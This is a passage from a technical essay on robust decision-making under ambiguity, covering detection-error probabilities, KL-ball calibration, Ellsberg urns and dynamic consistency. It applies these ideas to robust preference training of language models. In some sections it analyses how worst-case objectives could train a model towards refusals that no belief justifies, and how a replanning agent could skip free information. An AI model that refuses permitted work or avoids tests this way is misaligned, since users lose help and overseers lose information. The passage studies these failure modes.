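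That advice matters for graders too. If they gave silence a fixed score in the drug example, silence would become a safe option, like the fixed-score refusal, and the worst-case objective could favour it.

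## How large should the worst-case set be?

The assistant that checks prescriptions stays silent if its adversary's KL ball has a radius below about 0.02 nats and warns if the radius is larger. Any prediction about a robustly trained model therefore depends on the radius η or the multiplier θ, and neither criterion sets its value. Economists usually choose the value with a statistical test, and take a worst case seriously only if the available data could easily fail to reveal it. For a large set of preference data, this standard allows so little robustness that it should hardly change the trained model. Machine-learning researchers mostly use other methods, which can allow far more robustness.

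### Doubts that the data cannot settle

Many economic models assume that people know the true probabilities, because people would eventually notice and correct any mistake. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, object that this assumes people have an unlimited history to learn from. They argue that economists have limited data and often can't tell which of several models is right, so the people in economic models should have about as much doubt, and should fear errors small enough that random shocks make them hard to detect.

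Anderson and colleagues argue that someone who discounts the future may do better to treat their doubt as permanent than to wait for more data, because ruling out the alternatives could take so long.

They measure doubt with the detection-error probability. Suppose a statistician knows that a sample came from either the reference model or the worst-case distribution, and picks whichever makes the sample more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of the statistician's error rates when the sample came from the reference model and when it came from the worst-case distribution. It is 50 percent if the two distributions are identical and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart.

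### From a multiplier to an error rate

Hansen and Sargent use this measure to choose θ in their 2008 book *Robustness*. The procedure, as Okubo (2018) describes it in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick a value of θ and solve for the worst-case distribution.
2. Simulate many samples from the reference model, each as long as the real one, and count how often a likelihood-ratio test picks the worst case.
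3. Simulate samples from the worst-case distribution and count how often the test picks the reference model.
4. Average the two error rates.
5. Repeat with other values of θ until the average is acceptable, often 10 to 20 percent.

In the coin bet with θ = 5, the worst-case chance of heads is 11.9 percent. This much doubt is reasonable for a player who has seen only eight flips, because the test's error rate is then about 10 percent. After 100 flips, the test would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Raising θ to 20 makes the worst-case chance 37.8 percent, which brings the error rate after 100 flips to about 11 percent and raises the value of the bet from 2.83 to 4.38.

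The same check changes the answer in the database example. The system that allowed for error in its model had θ = 50, which implies a worst-case failure rate of 46 percent. With 100 past upgrades, a test would fail to distinguish that rate from 5 percent less than once in a million times. If the test's error rate is set at 10 percent, the worst-case failure rate is only about 12 percent, which corresponds to a θ of about 147. The full upgrade is then worth 28.7 hours, so the system should recommend it over the partial one, which saves 20 hours.

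### When the data follow a bell curve

Suppose the observations are independent and follow a bell curve, and the worst case shifts its mean by d standard deviations. Each observation then adds d²/2 nats of divergence. After n observations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio also follows a bell curve. Its mean is −nd²/2 under the reference model and nd²/2 under the worst case, and its standard deviation is d√n under both. The test errs when the logarithm has the wrong sign, so the error rate is

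$$p=\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt n}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula also gives the largest shift and the largest divergence that fit a chosen error rate.

| Error rate | Shift of the mean, in standard errors | Divergence over the whole sample (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 2.56 | 3.28 |
| 5% | 3.29 | 5.41 |
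| 1% | 4.65 | 10.82 |

A lower error rate means more robustness, because the decision maker also guards against distributions that the data would usually rule out. At a 10 percent error rate, the worst case is 2.56 standard errors from the estimated mean, somewhat outside a 95 percent confidence interval.

The total divergence doesn't depend on n, so the radius per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With multiplier preferences, the worst case shifts the mean of a bell curve by σ/θ standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of utility. An error rate of 10 percent therefore requires a θ of about σ√n/2.56. For the coin bet, θ is about 20 after 100 flips and about 195 after 10,000. A designer who follows this rule raises θ as the data grow, and so allows for less and less error in the model.

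Okubo proves that the formula is exact for several standard models of consumption. Earlier researchers had simulated between 200,000 and a million samples for each value of θ. For more complicated models, Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error rate, but it can be loose. In the bell-curve case, the bound is 22 percent when the actual rate is 10 percent.

### How much risk aversion can doubt replace?

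In the data economists often use to study the gap between stock returns and safe returns, American stocks earned an average of 2.27 percent a quarter and safe assets earned 0.32 percent. Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that aversion to known risks could explain the gap, but only with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 50. Someone with a coefficient of 50 would give up 8.7 percent of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 percent of it. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found coefficients that high in people's portfolios, insurance choices or wages.

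*Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009) reinterprets Tallarini's risk-aversion coefficient as a measure of doubt. A consumer with multiplier preferences and logarithmic utility (a risk-aversion coefficient of only 1) ranks consumption plans exactly as Tallarini's consumer does. The paper therefore chooses the parameter by detection-error probability instead of by experiments on attitudes to risk.

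QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on the paper, calculates how risk-averse such a consumer would appear after seeing 235 quarters of American data. It uses two models of consumption, a random walk, in which shocks are permanent, and a model in which consumption gradually returns to a trend.

| Error rate | Apparent risk aversion, random walk | Apparent risk aversion, return to trend |
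|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 34 |
| 20% | 23 | 110 |
| 10% | 34 | 168 |
| 5% | 44 | 215 |
| 1% | 62 | 303 |

In the random-walk model, an error rate of 10 percent corresponds to a worst case in which average consumption growth falls from 0.495 to 0.411 percent a quarter. The drop is hard to notice because quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Yet after 60 years, it leaves consumption about 18 percent lower.

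Doubts of this size explain much of the return on stocks but not all of it. Matching the market requires an apparent risk aversion of about 50 in the random-walk model and 250 in the other. Okubo calculates that the error rate at those values is about 3 percent in both models. At an error rate of 10 percent, the random-walk model produces about two thirds of the observed extra return per unit of standard deviation, and at 20 percent it produces less than half. Barillas and colleagues accordingly write that plausible error rates "approach" the required values.

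The calculations also show that θ is a poor measure of doubt when the model changes. A θ of 5.98 gives an error rate of 10 percent in the random-walk model but 40 percent in the other model. Getting a 10 percent rate in that second model takes a θ of 1.20. When Barillas and colleagues hold the error rate fixed instead of θ, the two models imply almost identical asset prices. A developer who switches to a reward model with more widely spread scores has the same problem, and could also solve it by holding the error rate fixed.

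QuantEcon also calculates that, at an error rate of 10 percent in the random-walk model, the consumer would give up 0.25 percent of consumption to remove the known risk in consumption and another 8.7 percent to remove doubt about the model. On this reading, high stock returns show how much people would value better knowledge of the economy rather than smoother growth.

According to the lecture, learning would not remove the doubt, because even 235 quarters of data do not give a precise estimate of average growth. This argument is more convincing at an error rate of 20 percent, where the worst case lies 1.68 standard errors from the estimate, than at 10 percent, where it lies 2.56 standard errors away.

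### A radius from a future test

The detection procedure starts from a decision problem, so each new problem requires a new search for θ. In *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, Balter and Pelsser (2015) instead choose the set of distributions before they consider any decision.

They imagine a test at some future date T. The set contains every alternative that the test would be too weak to distinguish from the reference model. Suppose the test may wrongly reject the reference model 5 percent of the time, and should detect a true alternative at least 80 percent of the time. The largest shift that remains in the set, in standard deviations per unit of time, is

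$$k=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.80)-\Phi^{-1}(0.05)}{\sqrt T}=\frac{0.84+1.64}{\sqrt T}=\frac{2.48}{\sqrt T}$$

Over the whole period, this comes to a divergence of 3.08 nats. A shift of this size gives a detection-error probability of about 11 percent, which is close to the usual standard.

The larger difference is that T is how long the decision maker expects the reference model's structure to hold, not the length of the past record. Balter and Pelsser argue that past data can't make a decision robust to future changes, and that the data already used to fit the reference model shouldn't also determine how much to doubt it.

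Their choice of the horizon T has large effects. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 expects stocks to earn 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 16 percent. Without doubts, the investor puts 78.1 percent of their wealth into stocks. The share falls to 41.6 percent with a horizon of 200 years and to 26.5 percent with 100 years. If the expected advantage is 4 points, the share falls from 52.1 percent without doubts to 0.42 percent with the 100-year horizon. Even a century of future data would leave a lot of doubt about average returns.

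Someone may also doubt both a model and the weights assigned to several models, as in Hansen and Sargent's version with two penalties. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses detection calculations to calibrate both doubts.

### Sixty thousand comparisons

Preference datasets are much larger than the records of most economic series. Suppose a developer has 60,000 independent comparisons. An error rate of 10 percent allows 3.28 nats over the whole dataset, or about 0.000055 nats per comparison. For such a small ball, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by about √(2η) standard deviations:

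$$\sqrt{2\times 0.000055}\approx 0.0105$$

The adversary can therefore raise the loss by only about 1 percent of a standard deviation. With an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.50, the loss rises to about 0.605. Even an error rate of 1 percent would raise it only to about 0.61.

A change this small should have almost no effect on what the model learns. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the matching θ is about 48. For the flexible policy considered earlier, training with KLDPO at that θ has the same effect as raising β by 2 percent in ordinary DPO. If the standard deviation is 0.1, θ is about 9.6 and the equivalent increase in β is 10 percent. Neither change would make a model that answers directly start to hedge or refuse, except where the two kinds of reply were already almost tied.

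The consumer's doubts matter more for two reasons. The consumer has 235 observations instead of 60,000, which allows about 250 times as much divergence per observation. Slightly slower growth each quarter also adds up to a large loss over a lifetime, whereas the loss in preference training is an average over separate comparisons, and an error in one doesn't carry over to the next.

### How machine-learning researchers choose

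The derivation of the method behind KLDPO doesn't determine the value of θ. Xu and colleagues call θ "some constant" and treat it as a temperature to tune. Their leaderboard results use values from 0.005 to 0.1. Jin and colleagues used a fixed radius of 0.01 nats, which by the 10 percent standard suits a sample of about 330 independent observations.

A developer can tune such a setting by cross-validation, training with several values and keeping the one that does best on comparisons left out of training. But comparisons drawn at random from the same dataset favour the model with the best average performance, so this method selects a more robust model only if robustness also improves that average, for instance by reducing overfitting. A developer worried about new users would learn more by leaving out all the comparisons from one country or one group of annotators.

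When the adversary alters reward scores, a developer can set the adversary's budget by running a pilot in which two reward models score the same few hundred replies. The budget is the typical gap between their scores. This comparison can't reveal errors that both models share, such as a penalty for hedging.

According to Balter and Pelsser, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) set the radius more formally, using the distribution of the estimated divergence in repeated samples, so that the ball works like a confidence interval. For a coin tossed n times, a 95 percent ball has a radius of about 1.92/n nats. With 20 possible outcomes, the radius is about 15.1/n, because the ball has to cover errors in many more directions. Comparisons between texts have no practical limit on the number of outcomes, so the rule doesn't easily give a radius for them.

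For WDPO, the Wasserstein version of their method, Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem in which the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the dataset. The theorem doesn't determine how large the radius should be for a given dataset. In the leaderboard experiments, they set it to 0.005 or 0.01.

### What the published temperatures imply

A rough calculation converts the temperatures used in KLDPO into divergences, which measure how far the weights are from equal. Suppose the losses in a batch of 128 comparisons follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a fairly narrow spread compared with about 0.8 for the three losses in the earlier example. The divergence can't exceed ln 128 = 4.85 nats, which it reaches when one comparison has all the weight.

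| θ | Divergence within the batch (nats) | Weight on the comparison with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 0.00005 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 98% |
| 0.005 | 4.85 | Almost 100% |

The first row gives the temperature that fits 60,000 comparisons and an error rate of 10 percent. The published temperatures are about 100 to 1,900 times smaller. By the same standard, even the largest of them would fit a dataset of only about seven comparisons. At a temperature of 0.01 or below, training would depend almost entirely on the worst-predicted comparison in each batch.

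The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation were only 0.01, as it might be early in training when all the losses are close to 0.693, a θ of 0.1 would imply a divergence of about 0.005 nats and a θ of 0.01 about 0.5. Even 0.005 nats is about 90 times the detection standard's limit. The divergences would also be smaller if the software calculated the weights over smaller groups, with a maximum of 2.08 nats for groups of eight comparisons.

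The published temperatures therefore need a justification other than uncertainty about the distribution that produced the training data. They may still be good choices, because a setting can help for other reasons, such as keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

### What the training sample cannot show

The most important objection to the detection standard is that it is too narrow for developers' purposes. It covers only distributions that could have produced the training sample without anyone noticing, but a model's users may differ from the annotators in ways that no number of training comparisons would reveal. If all 60,000 comparisons come from one country, they show precisely what annotators there prefer but very little about people elsewhere.

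In the disputed pair, the adversary raised the dissenters' share from 10 to 30 percent, a divergence of 0.154 nats. At an error rate of 10 percent, the worst-case set is large enough to include this shift if 24 annotators judged the pair. With 1,000 annotators, it includes a rise only to about 12.5 percent. But if dissenters make up 30 percent of users in a new market, the larger set is the right one, however many annotators the developer consulted in its home market.

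Balter and Pelsser's future test partly answers this objection. Suppose a developer expects to notice a change in users' preferences after 1,000 new comparisons and then retrain the model. Their formula allows a radius of 0.0031 nats per comparison, 56 times the radius from the training sample but only a fiftieth of the radius needed to cover the new market. For a change that large, the developer would have to collect comparisons from the new users, or at least estimate how much they differ from groups already in the data.

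The comparisons may also carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Suppose 60 raters each judged 1,000 pairs, and the losses on any two pairs judged by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,180 independent comparisons. The radius at 10 percent rises to 0.0028 nats, and the worst-case loss exceeds the average by about 7 percent of a standard deviation instead of 1 percent. If all the raters followed the same flawed instructions, this correction would be too small.

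Finally, the acceptable error rate is a matter of judgement. No theorem shows that 10 percent is better than 5 or 20, and averaging the two errors treats them as equally serious, although failing to notice a dangerous change may be much worse than a false alarm. Balter and Pelsser let the two rates differ. With a large sample, this judgement matters less than the choice of which data to count. If the prescription assistant's developer has records of 10,000 prescriptions, the adversary can raise the chance of danger only from 5 to about 6 percent, even at an error rate of 1 percent, and the assistant still gives no warning. A hospital where 15 percent of prescriptions are dangerous would need the warnings, but the developer can learn this rate only from the hospital's own records.

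## Are ambiguity-averse agents incoherent?

If the developer adds the hospital's records, the prescription assistant begins to give warnings, which is a reasonable response to new evidence. Critics of ambiguity aversion argue that it also leads to changes that no evidence explains. An ambiguity-averse agent may act on one probability when betting on an event and on another when betting against it. It may also abandon a plan halfway, or turn down free information to stop itself from doing so. Abandoning plans is mainly a problem for agents that recalculate the worst case at every step. An agent that calculates it once and keeps to the result avoids this problem, though it faces other objections.

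### Two odds for one coin

In the coin bet, a KL ball of 0.328 nats lowers the chance of heads to 11.9 percent for a player who bets on heads and raises it to 88.1 percent for one who bets on tails. Suppose a player owns one ticket that pays 10 on heads and another that pays 10 on tails, so together they pay 10 for certain. A trader offers 2 for the heads ticket. The player values that ticket alone at 1.19, so a player who considers only this offer sells. The trader then buys the tails ticket for 2, and the player has 4 instead of a certain 10.

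A Dutch book is a set of deals that loses money whatever happens. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, warns that people who apply a worst-case rule separately to each choice can accept one, because no single probability distribution fits all their choices. The player with the tickets could have avoided the loss by considering both tickets together before selling the first, since the pair is worth at least 10 under every distribution.

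Sims expects that most people, and certainly most policymakers, would change their behaviour if someone showed them consequences like these. On this view, the worst case is a useful shortcut when time is short, not an improvement on expected utility. It can suggest a prior, but the decision maker should then examine that prior and discard it if it makes no sense. Sims wants central banks to be much stricter about such shortcuts than someone buying a washing machine needs to be.

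Some earlier examples pass this check more easily than others. The central bank with a ball of 0.082 nats acts as if its instrument has a 70 percent chance of being weak, which might be reasonable. The system that used θ = 50 to assess a database upgrade had a worst-case failure rate of 46 percent, although only 5 of 100 upgrades had failed. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, ran a similar check on a policy that guards against the worst of four economic models. They found that the priors that would justify it leaned strongly towards one of the four.

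Sims also complains that the studies of monetary policy guarded against the wrong errors. They varied a model's coefficients but assumed, for instance, that the central bank could never lose control of a deflationary spiral. Robust preference training has a similar gap when it reweights annotators' comparisons but the main doubt is about the preferences of people who supplied none.

### Is the worst case a belief?

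In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that the "beliefs" in theories of ambiguity aversion have little to do with what economists normally mean by the word. Savage's theory separates a person's tastes from their beliefs. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely rain is, but not what to enjoy. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), sets two conditions for calling something a belief. It must change only in response to facts, and the choices it supports after some news must agree with the plans it supported before.

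The 11.9 percent chance of heads does not qualify as a belief, because it becomes 88.1 percent when the player switches sides. The KL ball is closer to a belief, since it is the same for both bets. But it is a set of distributions, and it is hard to say how such a set should be updated on new information.

In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues use the adversary to find where a decision rule is fragile and how badly it could perform, and they don't treat the worst case as a belief. They also show that a robust rule is the best rule under one fixed distribution if it makes no difference whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first. For example, an ordinary bank would choose the same rate rise of 0.94 points if it thought the instrument had a 70 percent chance of being weak, so an observer who saw only that decision would have no grounds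 for calling the bank irrational.

The condition on the order of moves matters. Suppose a player can bet on heads, bet on tails or take a sure 4. With θ = 5, each bet is worth 2.83 to the player, who therefore takes the 4. No belief about the coin justifies this choice, because whatever the chance of heads, at least one of the bets pays 5 or more on average. The player would do better to pick a side by tossing a second, fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 5 however biased the first coin is.

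Disagreement between reward models can create the same situation. Suppose one model scores two answers at 10 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 10, and both score a refusal at 4. With equal weight on the models and θ = 5, the adjusted reward of Hahami and colleagues is 2.83 for each answer and 4 for the refusal. Yet under every possible weighting of the two models, at least one answer has a higher average score than the refusal. The developer would be training the language model towards a refusal that is not the best reply under any belief about the reward models. This is an inference from the formula, and it is unclear how often real reward models disagree this neatly.

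Nehring (2009, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to justify the ambiguity-averse choices in Ellsberg's experiments. But he argues that a person who aims at robustness may legitimately make choices that depend on context and don't fit one set of probabilities.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the other side or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be wary. They cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy. Of the participants who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery, 96 percent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of those who could not were averse to it. In a published reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe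 that most participants, across several countries and age groups, are making the same mistake.

This explanation arguably gives a developer a better reason for caution than it gives a player at the urn. The urn's contents do not depend on the player's bet, but preference training raises the probability of whatever the reward model overrates, so it selects for the reward model's errors.

### A plan that falls apart

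Al-Najjar and Weinstein add an announcement to Ellsberg's example, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio (they name the colours differently). Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. The player wins 10 if it is yellow, and otherwise bets on red or black and wins 10 for the right colour.

Suppose the player judges each plan by the worst possible ratio. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so its chance of winning is two thirds whatever the ratio. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, so its chance could be as low as one third. The player therefore plans to bet on black.

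The announcement is "not yellow". If the urn holds k black balls, the chance that the ball is red is now 30/(30 + k), which lies between one third and one.

| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Value before the announcement | Value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.67 | 0 |
| Red | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The player switches to red. In the worst case for red, the urn has 60 black balls and a bet on red still has a one-third chance of winning, whereas in the worst case for black, the urn has no black balls and a bet on black is sure to lose. Before the announcement, a shortage of black balls did not hurt the plan to bet on black, because each missing black ball was replaced by a yellow one, which also won. Now that the announcement has ruled out yellow, a shortage of black balls lowers the chance of winning.

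In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways an agent can handle a conflict between its original plan and what seems best later. A myopic agent does whatever seems best at each moment, a resolute agent keeps to the original plan, and a sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, each type of agent does something most economists would find absurd.

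The myopic player can lose money for certain. Suppose the bet on "red or yellow" is free, and the right to choose between red and black after the announcement costs 0.10. The player pays for that right, intending to bet on black, but then bets on red. Whatever the colour of the ball, the player ends up with 0.10 less than the free bet would have paid.

The resolute player's choice can depend on a sunk cost. Suppose a yellow ball pays nothing unless the player first pays a fee. The best plan without paying is to bet on red, which is worth 3.33, and the best plan after paying is to bet on black, which is worth 6.67 minus the fee. The player therefore pays a fee of 3 and bets on black, but declines a fee of 4 and bets on red. Yet after "not yellow" the player has the same evidence and the same two bets in both cases. The cases differ only in the money already spent and a prize for yellow that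 the player can no longer win.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed rules for updating the set of distributions so that the player still wants to follow the plan. Under these rules, a player who paid the fee could ignore every ratio with fewer than 15 black balls, which makes black as good a bet as red. A player who did not pay would keep all the ratios. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing the player has learned justifies treating those ratios differently.

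The sophisticated player foresees the switch to red. This player would rather pick a bet without hearing the announcement, because "black or yellow" is worth 6.67 and listening leads to "red or yellow", which is worth 3.33. The player would pay up to 3.33 to avoid hearing free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange in a theory meant to describe people who lack reliable information.

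### Two defences of the player

Siniscalchi accepts these derivations but doesn't conclude that ambiguity-averse agents are incoherent. Expected utility is easy to use over time because it satisfies both dynamic consistency (people carry out the plan they judged best at the start) and consequentialism (only what can still happen affects a choice). No theory can combine both properties with the full range of attitudes to ambiguity. Siniscalchi thinks two of the three are enough, and defends giving up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated player then chooses the best plan among those they will actually follow.

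On this account, the player refuses to listen in order to commit to the plan, not out of an aversion to information. Hearing the announcement would bring information but also give the player a chance to abandon the plan. In the urn example, the information has no value to offset that risk, because the player could win on "black or yellow" without it.

In another of Siniscalchi's examples, the information does have value, but only to a player who can commit to a plan. Without an announcement, the player can bet only on "red or yellow" or on "black", and the better bet, "red or yellow", is worth 3.33. An announcement of whether the ball is yellow lets the player bet on yellow if it is and on black if it is not. This plan wins on "black or yellow" and is worth 6.67, so a player who could commit to it would pay up to 3.33 for the announcement. A player who can't commit switches to red after hearing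 "not yellow" and ends up with 3.33 again, so the announcement adds nothing.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who flushes away cigarettes cannot reason away the craving, but a player who dislikes the results of their own model of uncertainty can change the model. Siniscalchi answers that the theory should start with preferences people still hold after thinking them over, and that disliking such preferences does not prove they are irrational.

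That answer is harder to apply to a machine, because a trained system may not have reflected on its preferences. Its developer has to decide whether to accept a system that gives something up to avoid a free test.

Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, questions whether the player has the announcement in mind when choosing a plan. In Hill's example, an investor in a drug company knows that a drug has a one in three chance of regular performance, but not how the remaining probability divides between good and bad. The argument about broken plans assumes that the investor expects to be told whether the performance is bad or not bad. An investor who thinks the company might say nothing has to plan for silence too. They may prefer one asset after "not bad" and the other after silence, in which case whichever asset they choose at the start matches one of their later preferences.

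Hill proves that if the investor expects exactly that announcement, dynamic consistency rules out Ellsberg's pattern. Agreeing to receive the information can therefore change the investor's set of distributions before the information arrives. Hill concludes that a consistent investor turns down information only if it would replace other information they expected.

Suppose the investor expects to learn whether the performance is regular, and someone offers to reveal whether it is bad. If the investor would get this information in addition to the expected news, there is never a reason to refuse it. If it would replace that news, the investor may become less sure of the odds. In Hill's example, the chance of regular performance was one third but could then be anything from 13 to 80 percent, and the investor would refuse the offer when facing some decisions.

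Hill's argument shows that Ellsberg's choices alone do not prove inconsistency. It is less persuasive for Ellsberg's urn, where a player can count the 30 red balls and know exactly what someone will announce. Such a player has to give up either Ellsberg's choices or dynamic consistency.

In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede part of the motivation for these theories. They credit the field's founders with exposing important weaknesses in the Bayesian method, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. The dispute is over whether ambiguity aversion is a good remedy.

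### Sets that survive the news

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by restricting the sets of distributions. Suppose the player will learn whether an event F has happened. Take any three members of the set, m, p and p′, and form the distribution

$$m(F)\,p(\cdot\mid F)+m(\text{not }F)\,p'(\cdot\mid \text{not }F)$$

The combination takes the probability of F from m, and the probabilities of later events from p if F happens and from p′ if it does not. The set is rectangular if it contains every such combination of its members. Epstein and Schneider prove that people who judge plans by their worst case at every date are dynamically consistent exactly when their set is rectangular and they update each member by Bayes' rule.

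The player's set for the urn is not rectangular when the announcement is about yellow. If the urn has no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is one third. If it has 60 black balls, the chance of red after "not yellow" is one third. Multiplying the two gives red an overall chance of one ninth, as if the urn held 10 red balls, and no ratio of black to yellow gives red that chance.

The set becomes rectangular if the player adds all the missing combinations. The chance of yellow then ranges from zero to two thirds and, separately, the chance of red after "not yellow" ranges from one third to one. In the worst case for "black or yellow", every ball is red, so that bet is worth 0, while "red or yellow" is still worth 3.33. The player therefore plans from the start to bet on red, and does so after the announcement.

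The player now sticks to the plan, but only because they guard against urns they know to be impossible. They also lose Ellsberg's preference for "black or yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that the original set is rectangular if the announcement concerns red, but not if it concerns black or yellow. They object that a theory of rational choice should specify what to do after any announcement. Epstein and Schneider themselves accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting in some cases. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found a similar condition for a theory that averages over models instead of using the worst case.

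### One KL ball for a whole history

Epstein and Schneider criticise robust control because a single KL ball over whole histories is not rectangular. The reason lies in how KL divergence adds up over time. For two coin flips, the divergence of the whole sequence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=D(Q_1\,\|\,P_1)+\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}\big[D(Q_2\,\|\,P_2)\big]$$

where Q₁ is the distribution of the first flip and Q₂ that of the second flip once the first is known. An adversary with 0.328 nats can spend them all on the first flip or all on the second. Combining those two distributions takes 0.656 nats, which puts the result outside the ball.

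Suppose a player holds a ticket on each of two flips, and each ticket pays 10 on heads. As calculated earlier, a shared ball of 0.328 nats lowers each chance of heads to about 22 percent, so the pair is worth 4.44. The player knows that a trader will offer 2 for the second ticket after the first flip. If the player planned to sell, the whole ball would apply to the first ticket and lower its value to 1.19, so the plan would be worth 1.19 + 2 = 3.19. This is less than 4.44, so the player plans to keep the second ticket. But if the player draws a new ball of 0.328 nats around the second flip once the first is over, the remaining ticket is worth only 1.19 to them, and they sell it for 2.

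Adding the missing combinations to the ball would prevent the reversal but make the player far more pessimistic. If the adversary spends its whole allowance on one outcome of the first flip, it can make tails certain on the second flip after that outcome. It can do this for either outcome, so a rectangular set must also include the combination, in which the second flip is always tails. The pair would then be worth only 1.19.

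Keeping track of the remaining allowance, as Hansen and colleagues do, also prevents the reversal. In the example, each flip uses 0.164 nats. With that much left, the second ticket is worth 2.22, so the player keeps it as planned. But someone who had owned only the second ticket would face the full 0.328 nats and sell. The same ticket is worth more to a player who once held another, which resembles the sunk-cost problem. For this reason, Al-Najjar and Weinstein list a version of Hansen and Sargent's approach among those in which updating depends on more than the facts.

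Multiplier preferences avoid this problem, because the price per nat is the same at every date and the total divergence is a sum over dates. The adversary's problem therefore separates into one problem for each step. If the penalty is discounted at the same rate δ as utility, the value of a plan at date t is

$$V_t=u_t-\delta\,\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{-V_{t+1}/\theta}\big]$$

The decision maker can plan backwards from the last date, and the plan that is best at the start remains best later. With θ = 5 and no discounting, the second ticket is worth 2.83 both before and after the first flip, whatever else the player owns, so the player keeps it.

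But as explained earlier, these preferences produce Ellsberg's pattern only if the player trusts the odds under each ratio and doubts how likely each ratio is. Suppose the urn holds either 0 or 60 black balls, with equal weight, and the adversary incurs a penalty of 1 per nat for shifting those weights. Before the announcement, "black or yellow" is worth 6.67 and "red or yellow" 4.03. After the announcement of "not yellow", black is worth 1.38 and red 3.62. The player again shows Ellsberg's pattern and again breaks the original plan. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, which uses KL divergence to measure doubts about a set of models, also describes dynamic consistency as a challenge in that setting.

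### The same condition in reinforcement learning

Engineers meet the same problem in robust Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines the odds of the next one. In the robust version, the agent knows only a set of possible odds. The usual assumption, which also goes by the name of rectangularity, is that the adversary can choose from a separate set 𝒫(s, a) for every state s and action a. The agent can then find its best policy by working backwards with

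$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big\}$$

where R is the immediate reward and γ the discount factor.

Using a rectangular set makes the problem much easier to solve, but it can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a software agent must get a long job and then a short one through a scheduler that favours one kind over the other. The long job succeeds with probability p and the short one with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance that both succeed is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose p separately for each job, which lowers the worst case to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, although no possible scheduler is that bad. If the agent had a fallback that worked 15 percent of the time, it would choose the fallback even though its original plan was more likely to succeed.

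### Fixed policies and systems that replan

The developer's algorithm approximately solves a worst-case problem during training. The language model doesn't solve one when it answers a user, and its policy stays the same throughout the conversation. If training scored whole conversations against a single adversary, the policy should behave like a resolute player who settled on a plan before the first announcement, so it need not abandon plans or avoid information. This claim and the predictions below are inferences from how training works, not results of experiments on language models.

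Training could still build a reversal into a fixed policy. Developers often split a conversation into separate prompts, each consisting of the text so far. If the adversary attacks the reply to each prompt separately, training could favour "bet on black" when a user asks for a plan and "bet on red" when the same user returns with the announcement. The model's advice would then be as inconsistent as the myopic player's, even though the model had calculated nothing. A tester could check for this by asking for the plan first and the decision later.

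Reversals are more likely in a system that searches for a new worst-case plan at each step. Suppose an agent looks after a server. One third of the server's failures come from the disk, and the rest come from the network or the memory in unknown proportions. Memory faults clear on their own, and the agent has time to prepare either a disk repair or a network repair, but not both. Preparing the network repair guarantees that two thirds of failures get fixed, including the memory faults, while preparing the disk repair might mean that only a third do. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore prepares the network repair. If a free test then rules out a memory fault, the agent switches to the disk repair, as the player at the urn switched to red. An agent that foresaw this switch would skip the test, even though it is free.

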